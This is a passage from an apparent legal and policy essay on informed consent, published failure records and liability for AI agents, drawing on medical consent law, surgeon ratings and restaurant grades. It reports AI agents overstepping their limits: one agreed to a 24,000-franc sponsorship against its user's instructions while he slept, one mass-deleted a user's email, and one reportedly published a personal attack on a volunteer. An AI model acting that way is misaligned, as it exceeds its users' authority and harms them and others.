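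Legislators have since moved the law in both states toward the middle. In *Jandre* (2012), Wisconsin's Supreme Court extended a doctor's duty to inform patients to cover tests for conditions the doctor hadn't diagnosed. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance complained that this took informed consent beyond its original purpose. In 2013 the legislature replaced the reasonable-patient standard with a reasonable-physician one, so *Johnson* is no longer a safe guide to Wisconsin law. Kokemoor might have lost under the new standard too, because his own experts testified that they would tell patients how experienced they were if asked.

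Pennsylvania took the opposite approach. FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation* describes how a 2002 statute, MCARE, widened informed consent after *Duttry*. Under the statute, a doctor who knowingly misrepresents his training or experience can be liable for failing to get informed consent, although a doctor who says nothing about them is still in a much safer position.

Alan Andersen's surgeon had no experience or training in the heart operation he performed on him in 2004. Andersen went into a coma and eventually needed a heart transplant. The Iowa Supreme Court, in an opinion by Wiggins, rejected the idea that a surgeon's inexperience can never be material. A dissenting justice replied that patients should recover damages only when a specific risk that the doctor concealed has occurred. A patient who never needed a blood transfusion, for instance, can't sue over not being warned that she might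 need one. The dissent has a point about how to frame the claim, because inexperience isn't itself an injury, but inexperience can make the injury that did occur more likely. At a later trial, Andersen's lawyer called the failure to obtain proper consent a "crime". The judge declared a mistrial and dismissed the case, and the Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) upheld that decision.

The argument for disclosure is in one respect stronger for AI agents than for surgeons, who often have too few cases for their own results to mean much. Even if all nine of the operations by Duttry's surgeon had gone perfectly, the upper bound on his failure rate would still have been 28%. A booking agent can complete thousands of bookings in a month. A general statement that AI agents make mistakes corresponds to Abrahamson's general figure of 10%, while the error rate for one version on one kind of trip corresponds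 to her figure of 40%.

Kokemoor's complaint about misleading statistics also applies to agents. A top surgeon may have a higher death rate than an average one because she accepts patients whom others turn away. Similarly, an agent can look better by declining difficult trips.

### Whether a failure rate describes the danger

Robinson's test requires both the probability and the severity of a harm, and a failure rate alone gives only the probability. A customer who reads it may expect wrong seats, but not a commitment she can't afford, like the one in the Davos case.

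Reporting an average loss doesn't solve the problem. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to a $31,000 contract, the expected loss would be $3.10 per task, and many people would accept that to avoid a week of e-mails. But for somebody with $5,000 in the bank, the contract could mean bankruptcy. A reasonable person in that position would want to know about the risk, just as Canterbury would have wanted to know about a 1% risk of paralysis. A developer can't know each customer's savings, but it can list the worst kinds of failure separately, with an example and an upper bound for each.

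Disclosure in medicine also covers the alternatives to a treatment, including doing nothing. For an agent that books travel, the alternatives would be booking the trip oneself, using a rival product, or letting the agent search but not pay. If the record has no figures for these, the customer can learn from it how dangerous the agent is but not whether an alternative would be safer.

### Understanding a risk that nobody can explain

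Developers often can't explain why an agent did what it did. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) distinguishes algorithms whose workings are kept secret by their makers from algorithms the makers can't explain, because nobody knows exactly which factors produce a result. It may seem that a user can't consent to a risk if even the developer doesn't understand its cause.

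Patients regularly consent to treatment without fully understanding it. Neither Spence nor the colleagues he consulted were certain what was wrong with Canterbury's spine, but Spence could still have told him that the operation leaves about one patient in a hundred paralysed. Stein's *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes explaining a technology from knowing its risks. A traveller who knows how often an agent buys the wrong ticket, and how much that usually costs, understands the danger better than an engineer who knows how the model works but has never seen those figures.

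An explanation of an agent's errors helps a user judge when the published figures apply to her. If the developer can tell customers that the agent misreads dates written in the European order, a customer in Chicago can mostly stop worrying and a customer in Paris can check every date. If the developer can tell them only that 0.5% of dates are wrong, neither customer knows whether her own risk is above or below that rate.

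A user's understanding of an agent also goes out of date. Kyle Wild, a Californian software engineer, uses an agent to pay parking tickets and text his friends. In The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* article on the Davos case, he says that an opinion of AI formed in June might be wrong by August. He was describing improvement, but an update can also introduce new faults. Unlike a patient, who consents to one operation on one day, someone who has used an agent for two years may be relying on an understanding of a version that no longer exists.

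### Freedom to refuse

Robinson required consent to be "free from imposition". Holiday travellers can usually meet this condition because they can still book on the airline's website. An employee whose company books all its travel through an agent may not have that choice. The Star reports that in February 2026 the payments company Block announced it was cutting 40% of its workforce in anticipation of what agents would do. An employee who has just seen that many colleagues leave is in a weak position to object to the office agent, even if its developer publishes its failures clearly.

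Market pressure is milder but harder to escape. If rival freelance event planners use agents to answer every enquiry within a minute, a planner who refuses to use one may lose her clients. If she gives in for that reason, courts would generally regard her as acting voluntarily, since people take many risks to earn a living. Morally, though, her consent is weaker than that of an enthusiast trying out a new product.

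Stein observes that early adopters of AI easily count as volunteers but seldom know much about the risks. By the time an agent has a long and detailed record, the technology may have spread so far that many of the people reading the record have to use the agent anyway. An employer could preserve some choice by letting staff approve purchases themselves and by paying for the agent's mistakes. A performance record would help employees argue for both.

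### Doctors' loyalty and sellers' interests

A doctor who obtains a patient's consent also has to recommend what is best for the patient. Robinson described patients' reliance on doctors as a kind of trust that creates obligations beyond those of an ordinary commercial deal. In *Johnson*, experts testified that Kokemoor should have told his patient about better-equipped surgeons elsewhere. A company selling a booking agent, by contrast, has no general duty to mention that a competitor's agent makes half as many mistakes. It mustn't deceive its customers and may have to warn them of dangers, but otherwise they are legally responsible for looking after their own interests.

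A patient who can't interpret a 10% risk can ask her doctor what it means for someone her age, and the doctor must answer in her interest. A customer who asks a seller about an agent's record will get an answer meant to sell the product, so the record has to make sense without an adviser who must act in the customer's interest. Comparisons between products have to come from a regulator, a consumer group or another outsider, because sellers don't have to make them.

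Cohen concludes that in the United States even doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped to form a recommendation. He thinks a duty to disclose this is somewhat more likely if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than to improve health. The last case has a close parallel in travel, where an AI agent might prefer hotels that pay its developer a commission.

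A company that advertises an agent as acting on the customer's behalf invites her to expect loyalty, as she would from a human representative. Whether a court would enforce that expectation is uncertain.

### What Heyneman agreed to

In the Davos case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent for a speaking slot or some meetings, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. According to The Star, the agent, called Tasklet, searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and secured a place after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

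He had clearly consented to the goal and to some of the means, such as contacting strangers in his name. The sponsorship served the same goal and wasn't absurd, since plenty of conferences give sponsors time on stage. But people who ask for a result don't automatically accept every way of getting it, and the newspaper reports that the deal went against his original instructions. A human assistant would have woken him or waited until morning.

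Surgeons face a version of this problem when they find something unexpected in a patient under anaesthetic. In 2011 a Wisconsin appeals court held that an orthopaedic surgeon was not negligent in performing an unplanned extra procedure on a patient's shoulder, according to AORN's *Court*, a news item from an association of operating-room nurses. An unconscious patient can't answer questions, and stopping may mean a second operation. Heyneman, by contrast, was only asleep, and the article mentions no deadline that would have prevented the agent from leaving him a message.

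Even if Tasklet's developer had published a performance record, Heyneman might not have learned of the risk from it. He asked for a speaking slot and the agent got him one, so a table of completed tasks could have listed the episode as a success. A record meant to inform consent has to show how often an agent went beyond its instructions, whether or not it achieved the goal.

### One consent, categories, or approval of each costly step

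In the simplest arrangement, the user consents once, when she installs the agent, and it then does whatever it considers useful. Some people knowingly choose something close to this. Wild accepts that his agent will make mistakes because human employees make them too, which is reasonable when little is at stake. Yao argues that one permission screen at the start does little once an agent has been acting for a long time. The user can't foresee the situations it will meet, and the agent itself may change. At a minimum, the developer should ask for consent again after any update that materially changes the agent's record.

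Consent by category is more precise. A user might let the agent search freely, send messages to people she already knows and spend up to $300 per trip, but never sign a contract. It is hard, though, to choose categories that match what she cares about. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for technical steps, such as running commands or using the network, but that these may not be the steps that matter legally. Permission to "send messages" would cover both an invitation to coffee and an acceptance of a 24,000-franc sponsorship. A spending limit on Heyneman's card would not have helped either, because the agent promised that he would pay but spent nothing itself.

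Even a sensible category can include behaviour that people don't expect. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an agent to organise her e-mail, and it began deleting thousands of messages. Yao discusses another agent, whose operator let it contribute to software projects and write a blog. After a volunteer rejected its code, the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him.

The third arrangement requires approval of each consequential step. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, recommends letting an agent draft e-mails freely but not send one without checking first. If that rule had also covered text messages, it would have prevented the sponsorship. It would also have stopped the agent from doing anything useful while Heyneman slept, and a long negotiation could have required dozens of approvals. A narrower rule would let the agent chat but require approval before it accepts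 an offer or names a price. The agent would have to recognise such messages reliably, and its failure rate at this would also be worth publishing.

Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, in which users say yes without reading. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Someone who approves requests at that rate will expect to approve the next one. The rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

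A study Anthropic published that February also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is sensible for a programmer who is at her desk and can undo a bad edit, but it doesn't help someone who is asleep in San Francisco while an agent negotiates with a stranger in Switzerland.

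Asking users for approval less often can therefore protect them better. Suppose an office manager's agent takes 2,000 actions a year. If it asks about all of them and she properly reads one request in ten, she prevents about 10% of the expected loss. If it asks only about the 100 riskiest actions, which account for 70% of the expected loss, and she properly reads eight in ten of those requests, she prevents 56% (0.7 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but asking less would lose its advantage only if she read the two-thousandth request nearly as carefully as the first.

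Developers can also reduce the number of requests for approval by limiting what an agent can damage. Many users of OpenClaw, a free agent that anyone can modify, bought a cheap Mac Mini to run it on so that it couldn't delete anything important. A separate computer protects the user's files, but it can't undo a promise the agent has sent to a conference organiser. A request for approval is most worth the interruption before the agent sends a message like that.

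Some users will turn off the requirement that an agent ask for approval. Yao would treat this as a real choice if the developer had explained what could go wrong and the user had turned approval off only for a specific kind of action. That choice would not give the agent blanket authority over legally significant acts. A performance record could support the choice by reporting results separately for agents that ask first and agents that don't. Heyneman could then have seen how much risk he was adding by leaving his agent running while he slept.

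## Whether people use published records when they choose

A failure rate for agents left running overnight could have helped Sebastian Heyneman only if he had looked at it before going to bed. The third promise in the 2024 proposal depends on users finding a performance record, understanding it and acting on it. AI agents are too new for anyone to have tested this over time. But heart patients, retirement savers and restaurant customers have had published records for years, and researchers have studied how those people responded.

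### Heart patients and surgeons' death rates

In 1992 Pennsylvania began publishing a guide to the death rates of every hospital and surgeon in the state that performed heart bypass operations. For *Use of Public Performance Reports* (1998), Schneider and Epstein surveyed patients by telephone to ask whether they had used it. They reached 474 of 673 eligible patients, all of whom had had a bypass at one of four hospitals within the past year.

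| | Patients | Share of 474 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the guide by the time of the survey | 93 | 20% |
| Had heard of it before the operation | 56 | 12% |
| Said the ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice | 11 | 2% |
| Said so and could state a rating correctly | 4 | under 1% |

After the interviewers described the guide, 58% of the patients said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. But many had had little time to decide and knew of few alternatives within a reasonable distance.

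The survey covers only four hospitals, depends on people's memories and leaves out patients who died. It also dates from 1996, when few patients could have looked up a surgeon online. New York publishes similar ratings. In a later study of 31 hospitals there between 1989 and 2002, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that patients who picked a top performer from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Yet Jha saw no real evidence that patients were using the ratings to choose, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings*.

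*Influence of Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards on Patient Referral* describes a 2011 survey of New York cardiologists, the doctors who refer patients for surgery. The ratings had been published for 20 years and nearly all the cardiologists knew about them, but they made little use of them and rarely discussed them with patients.

A traveller choosing a booking agent has more time than a heart patient and can easily switch to another agent. She also has much less at stake, so she has less reason to look at published records.

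### Adjusting for harder cases

A surgeon who accepts very ill patients will lose more of them, so New York adjusts its death rates for risk. Hospitals report whether each bypass patient died in hospital and which of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, the patient had. Statisticians then use logistic regression, a method that turns a set of characteristics into a probability, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. The average of those chances is the hospital's predicted death rate. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, calculate the adjusted rate like this:

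Adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ predicted rate) × statewide average

An AI agent's record needs something similar, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that across all booking agents 0.5% of simple return flights go wrong, 4% of group bookings do, and the overall average is 1.5%. Two agents have these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group bookings | 20% | 50% |
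| Observed failure rate | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Predicted failure rate | 1.2% | 2.25% |
| Adjusted failure rate | 1.75% | 1.2% |

Agent A has the lower observed rate but does worse than an average agent would with the same bookings, while Agent B does better than an average agent would with its bookings. Neither developer could work this out alone, because the predicted rates depend on results from the whole market. New York can calculate predicted rates for hospitals because it collects the same data from all of them. Until somebody does that for agents, a developer can at least publish separate results for each type of task.

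### How surgeons and hospitals responded

Risk adjustment accounts only for what the hospital records. A database may show that a patient has diabetes but not how badly it has damaged her health, which a surgeon can see by examining her. A surgeon who fears a poor rating can therefore turn away patients who are riskier than their records show. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the ratings led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

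Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, checked this against the Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Because surgeons can choose which patients get a bypass, the researchers followed not only bypass patients but also about 1.77 million heart attack patients, a group surgeons don't select. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year.

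By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the whole increase was among healthier people. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, against an average of roughly 9% for all such patients. One good effect of the ratings was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the ratings had left patients worse off.

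They limited this conclusion to the short run because they had at most four years of data after publication began. As a remedy, they suggested judging hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, not just those who get the operation. For a booking agent, that would again mean counting the requests it declines.

Cutler and colleagues found more favorable evidence on New York's ratings, using data on the state's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having a significantly high death rate, the hospital lost about five of its roughly 50 bypass patients a month, nearly all of them less severely ill. Its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.82%. Hospitals that the state identified as unusually good had no detectable gain in patients.

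Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the earlier average includes the bad period that led to the hospital's poor rating. The general decline in New York's death rate is even weaker evidence, because Massachusetts had no such ratings in the early 1990s and its death rate fell by a similar amount.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York, so they could not have detected a rise in caution that affected all the state's surgeons equally. Poorly rated hospitals may well have improved while surgeons across the state became more reluctant to operate on very ill patients.

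### Fees and returns in retirement plans

Since 2012, 401(k) plans have had to send savers a chart comparing their funds every year, so savers don't have to look for the figures. *Out of Sight No More?* (Kronlund, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2021) examined how savers divided their money among the funds in their plans before and after this change. Savers became significantly more attentive to fees, and also more attentive to short-term returns. The effects were stronger in plans with large average contributions and weaker in plans that offered many funds.

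The researchers concluded that neither a general trend among investors nor employers' changes to the funds on offer explained these results. But the rule applied to nearly all such plans at once, so the researchers had no similar group of savers without the chart to use as a comparison.

The chart encouraged savers to look at both fees and last year's winners. Looking at fees usually helps them. If a fund earns 6% a year before fees, $10,000 grows to about $49,800 over 30 years with a 0.5% fee, and to about $43,200 with a 1% fee. Looking at last year's winners is less useful. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) found that fees and common movements in share prices explain almost all of the tendency for good or bad returns to continue, leaving little sign of skilled managers.

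An experiment in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) shows how an accurate figure can mislead. Participants divided $10,000 among four funds that tracked the same index of American shares, and the researchers rewarded them according to how their choices later performed. The sensible choice was the fund with the lowest fees, but most participants didn't minimise fees even when the researchers showed them what the fees were. They gave a lot of weight to each fund's average return since launch, which differed mainly because the funds had started on different dates.

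Lifetime failure rates could mislead an agent's customers in the same way. An agent launched in a quiet spring would look better than an equally good one launched just before a winter of cancelled flights. Recent results should get more weight for agents than for funds, because older ones may come from an earlier version, but the figures being compared have to cover the same months.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

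In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, and in response to the footage they also began giving each one a card with a letter grade in January 1998. Many cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the county's inspection results from 1996 to 1998, along with confidential tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. They reported three effects:

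- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Revenue had not varied with hygiene before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the third finding, the fall in illness, in 61% of the debates examined. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had accepted the finding themselves until they tried to design a trial of grades in Seattle.

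They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and saw that a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California had peaked around 1994. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling when grading began. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, it produced almost the same "effect". After they corrected the comparison, the effect of the grades disappeared.

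Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They confirmed that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant. They suggested this might be because the grades also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began before the grades did, so Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument.

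Their criticism also weakens the first finding, although they didn't re-examine it. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient, and Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to rule out leniency. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but it is now less clear how much of that increase came from cleaner kitchens. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found serious flaws in how grading worked. In New York, for example, scores varied a good deal from one inspector to another.

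The effect on revenue remains, and other evidence supports it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and by a further 9% when Yelp showed a prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants. The city's findings were the same in both cases, so the further fall came from the way Yelp displayed them.

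### The case against mandated disclosure

Some scholars think laws requiring disclosure are almost always a mistake. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Carl Schneider, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The two law professors had made the argument at length in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They argue that legislators like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little, that companies have little incentive to disclose well, and that people can't use what they get because a single document is often too long to absorb and there are far too many of them.

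Even a short, clear performance record is one of too many documents. A customer receives it along with the agent's terms of service, its privacy notice and similar papers from every other company she deals with that week. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can harm the people it is meant to help. For example, a legislature that has required a booking agent's developer to publish failure rates may feel that it has dealt with the problem and never require a confirmation step. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to ask which problems need a serious response and what would help.

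Critics reply that the two professors generalise too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overlook many cases where disclosure seems to work. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue that disclosure works when it is simple and reaches people as they decide. Their model is Los Angeles's restaurant grades. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of the professors' book, thinks the best design is still an open question.

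Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe what happened to Pennsylvania's surgical guide very well. But their claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed" is too strong, since savers responded to a chart and diners responded to letter grades in restaurant windows. Their critics' general position is stronger, though the critics have less evidence that disclosure made anyone healthier, because its effect on food poisoning is disputed.

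### What the successes had in common

The three kinds of record differ in ways that help explain why people used some of them more than others:

| | Surgical guide | 401(k) chart | Restaurant grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have to read | Ratings of many hospitals and surgeons | Several figures for each fund | One letter |
| When they see it | If they look for it | At least once a year | At the door |
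| What makes it comparable | Risk adjustment | Standard periods and a market index | A common scoring system |
| A way to game it | Refuse very ill patients | Merge a poor fund into a better one | Press inspectors for leniency |

Three cases are too few to prove which feature mattered most, but they suggest how to present an agent's record. A table on the developer's website would resemble the surgical guide. The agent could instead show one relevant line just before the customer gives her card details: "About 1 in 60 group bookings like this one goes wrong, compared with about 1 in 100 when people book for themselves."

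Showing each customer only the figure that applies to her eases the conflict between brevity and detail. A restaurant has to show everyone the same letter grade, but a booking agent can pick the figure for a school trip or a simple return flight, depending on what the customer is planning. The full record can stay on the website for auditors and journalists.

Gaming is harder to prevent. A grade card costs almost nothing to print, but Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to support its restaurant grades, and somebody would also have to pay for the checking behind a trustworthy failure rate for agents. Simple grades also suit restaurants better than some other services. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie cautioned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them, and that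 customers who want different things can't all use the same grade. By that reasoning, a simple grade would suit a booking agent better than an agent that manages somebody's savings.

### Companies, insurers and rivals as readers

Many individual users would be right not to study a record. Suppose one agent botches 0.5% of bookings and another 1%, and each botched booking costs $400. Someone who takes six trips a year saves $12 a year by choosing the better agent (6 × 0.005 × $400). If she values her time at $20 an hour, an hour spent reading the records costs her more than she saves. A company that makes 20,000 bookings a year would save $40,000, so it can afford to have an employee read the records carefully. If the company then persuades the developer of the worse agent to fix it, the traveller benefits too.

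The evidence on whether large buyers in medicine behave this way is mixed. Dranove and colleagues write that many private insurers and groups of large employers use hospital death rates to decide which hospitals and doctors to include in their plans. The Commonwealth Fund fact sheet *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005) also reports that New York's ratings influenced insurers' contracts, but Cutler and colleagues cite contrary research.

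The people whom a record describes may be its most attentive readers. Jonathan Kolstad, an economist whose work Knowledge at Wharton describes, thinks that using ratings to change patients' behaviour may target the wrong audience. His paper *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) separated two reasons why Pennsylvania's surgeons might improve after the state rated them. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to the financial incentive to attract patients.

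Before publication, surgeons knew how many of their own patients had died but not how their results compared with other surgeons' after allowing for risk. A developer is in the same position, since it can count the allergy notes its own agent loses but needs its rivals' figures to discover that their agents lose half as many. Publication gives developers this comparison. AI engineers may care less than surgeons do about how they compare, but their managers will care about losing customers.

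Insurers have the most direct financial interest in an agent's failure rate, and some have begun to ask about it. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering cover for losses caused by faulty AI tools, through a start-up called Armilla. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if performance later deteriorates, so it requires a performance record. The company gave the example of a chatbot that at first gave correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%. In July 2025 another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched with a plan to combine a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

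The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Better data on how often agents fail might change their minds, because insurers need it to set a sensible price for coverage.

Government buyers want performance data too. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to buy AI on terms that let them monitor and evaluate how it performs.

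Insurance premiums and indemnities can signal an agent's quality to people who never read its performance record, and customers could compare agents by their premiums. But insurers and large buyers can demand the performance figures under a confidentiality agreement, so their interest gives developers a strong reason to measure failures and a much weaker reason to publish them.

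## What a user's consent does to legal claims, and whom it cannot bind

If a customer reads an agent's performance record and uses the agent anyway, that choice may count against her in court. In the earlier example, an agent rebooked a traveller's flight and dropped the note about her nut allergy. Suppose her hospital stay cost $10,000, the developer was careless, and its record had disclosed that the agent lost one note in every 2,000 rebookings. The developer's lawyer will argue that she knew about the danger and accepted it. She could recover all of the $10,000, part of it or nothing, depending on what she signed, what she knew and where she sued.

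### Waivers, known dangers and shared blame

Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. According to Stein, a defendant normally has to prove that the person knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, realised it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and faced it voluntarily.

Express assumption of risk is an explicit agreement, usually a signed waiver, in which a user gives up claims in advance. If a valid waiver covered the developer's carelessness, the traveller would recover nothing. At least 46 American states allowed such waivers in January 2022.

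Implied assumption of risk arises from a person's conduct and needs no signature. Some dangers are part of an activity even when everyone takes care. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement* (1929), a man broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride with a moving belt that made people fall over. He recovered no damages because falling over was the obvious point of the ride.

The traveller's case is different because the developer's carelessness created the danger. In some states she would still recover nothing if she knew that the agent lost allergy notes and relied on it anyway. More than half the states have rejected at least part of the defence, usually the part that would bar her claim. They mostly treat her choice as comparative fault and divide the damages according to each party's share of the blame.

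| What the court finds | What she recovers |
|---|---|
| She didn't know about the risk and wasn't careless | $10,000 |
| She signed a valid waiver | $0 |
| She knew about the risk, in a state that keeps the full defence | $0 |
| She was 30% to blame, in a comparative-fault state | $7,000 |
| She was 60% to blame, in a state that always divides the damages | $4,000 |
| She was 60% to blame, in a state that bars claimants who are mostly at fault | $0 |

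In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed at all to her injury generally recovers nothing.

Even if she had read the record, she may not have been careless in failing to phone the airline. Suppose the call would have taken ten minutes, worth about $3.33 if she values her time at $20 an hour. The Hand formula compares that with the expected loss from a rebooking. If every lost note led to a $10,000 hospital bill, the expected loss would be $5, and she should have called. If only one lost note in ten did, it would be 50 cents, and she didn't need to call, although pain and the risk of death would strengthen the case for calling. A low published failure rate can therefore help an injured user show that she relied on the agent reasonably.

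### Stein, Chamberlain and Yao on accepting the risks of AI

Early users of AI act voluntarily but seldom know the risks, so Stein thinks courts could apply the defence that a user accepted the risk too broadly or too narrowly. If courts assume that anyone who tries a new technology accepts its dangers, most injured users will get no compensation. If they require users to have understood the dangers, developers will rarely be able to use the defence, since few users have any background in computing.

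Older cases give users some support. In *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery* (1987), Nebraska's highest court held that a man injured by a machine could not have assumed the risk of a hydraulic defect he didn't know about. By the same reasoning, travellers who know that AI agents make mistakes haven't accepted the risk that the one they use loses allergy notes.

The defence of assumption of risk can sometimes succeed even when the risk is new. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that a cancer patient had assumed the risk of an unconventional treatment. She at least knew that she was turning down the conventional one, but a traveller who uses an AI agent instead of an ordinary booking form may not know that the form was safer.

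Stein would borrow two rules from informed consent. A developer using the defence would have to disclose more about the risks. For users without special expertise, courts would ask whether a reasonable person would have known and appreciated the risk, not whether the user actually did. An AI engineer would still be judged on her own knowledge. Stein worries that the present test lets people enjoy a new technology while staying oblivious to risks that others understand.

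Under the objective test, a developer could defeat a claim by someone who had no idea of the danger, on the ground that a reasonable customer would have known. Her failure to recognise the danger looks more like carelessness than consent, and comparative fault would reduce her damages for carelessness without necessarily eliminating them. Stein acknowledges the similarity but wants to keep a separate defence for cases where the claimant was foolhardy rather than negligent.

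Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues that the defence should not apply to harms caused by AI at all, because many people are unaware of the risks and these harms don't fit the doctrine's purposes or established limits. In Chamberlain's view, allowing the defence would let developers escape liability and leave victims with nothing. Chamberlain accepts that developers may limit their liability in other ways, but says they must build AI thoughtfully and reasonably or face the consequences.

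This argument is good for people who knew nothing of the danger, but weaker for someone who read a precise failure rate just before switching off the agent's safety checks. Yao takes a position between the other two, arguing that a waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk may support the defence or increase the user's share of the blame.

A published record would have a different legal effect under each of the three views. For Chamberlain, it could still serve as a warning but would not revive the defence. Under Stein's objective test, a prominent record might defeat claims even by customers who never opened it, which would give developers a strong reason to publish one. For Yao, a record could make a waiver specific enough to count, for example by stating next to the "unattended mode" switch how often agents in that mode commit their users to payments they haven't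 approved.

Under the traditional test, which depends on what the user actually knew, the developer would have to show that she had seen the figure. A table on a website would be weak evidence of that, since hardly any of Pennsylvania's heart patients used the state's published ratings, and a line on the payment screen would be much stronger. Yao's view, combined with comparative fault, seems the fairest of these approaches, because a user would lose compensation only for ignoring something the developer had clearly told her.

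### Limits on waivers

Courts won't enforce every waiver that a customer signs. The leading American case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), in which a hospital made a patient sign away any claim for negligence before it admitted him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver and listed six features of a business that make such agreements suspect:

1. It is of a kind that the state normally regulates.
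2. It provides a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity.
3. It offers the service to any member of the public, or to anyone who meets set standards.
4. It has much more bargaining power than its customers.
5. It uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
6. It has control over the customer or her property, which exposes her to its carelessness.

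A waiver can fail even if the business lacks some of these features. An agent that books holidays has several of them, but few people need one. An agent that renews prescriptions and pays bills for someone who can't easily do so herself is much more like the hospital. The fifth feature suggests that a developer could make a waiver fairer by letting customers pay extra for protection against losses. In the earlier example of 40,000 bookings, an extra $0.25 per booking would have covered the customers' remaining losses.

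Stein notes that courts are also reluctant to enforce waivers between employers and employees, who often can't afford to refuse. This matters to office workers whose companies make them use an agent. Waivers often cover only ordinary negligence. In 2007, California's Supreme Court held that a release for a recreational programme generally can't excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. A performance record could therefore work against a developer that relies on a waiver. Figures that prove the user knew about a serious fault also prove the developer did, and the developer may have been grossly negligent if it left the fault unrepaired.

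Product liability law is stricter about waivers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller of new products can't use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. If a court counted the booking agent as a product, the traveller's waiver would probably not stop her from suing over her hospital bills. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly bars contracting out of liability, and a 1993 EU directive makes unfair terms in standard consumer contracts non-binding.

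These rules give the most protection against physical injury. The contract is much more likely to limit what a customer can claim if she has lost only money.

### The terms that users accept

Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2026 to build agents that buy things for their users. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asks whether Visa will take responsibility if its AI buys something the customer doesn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't.

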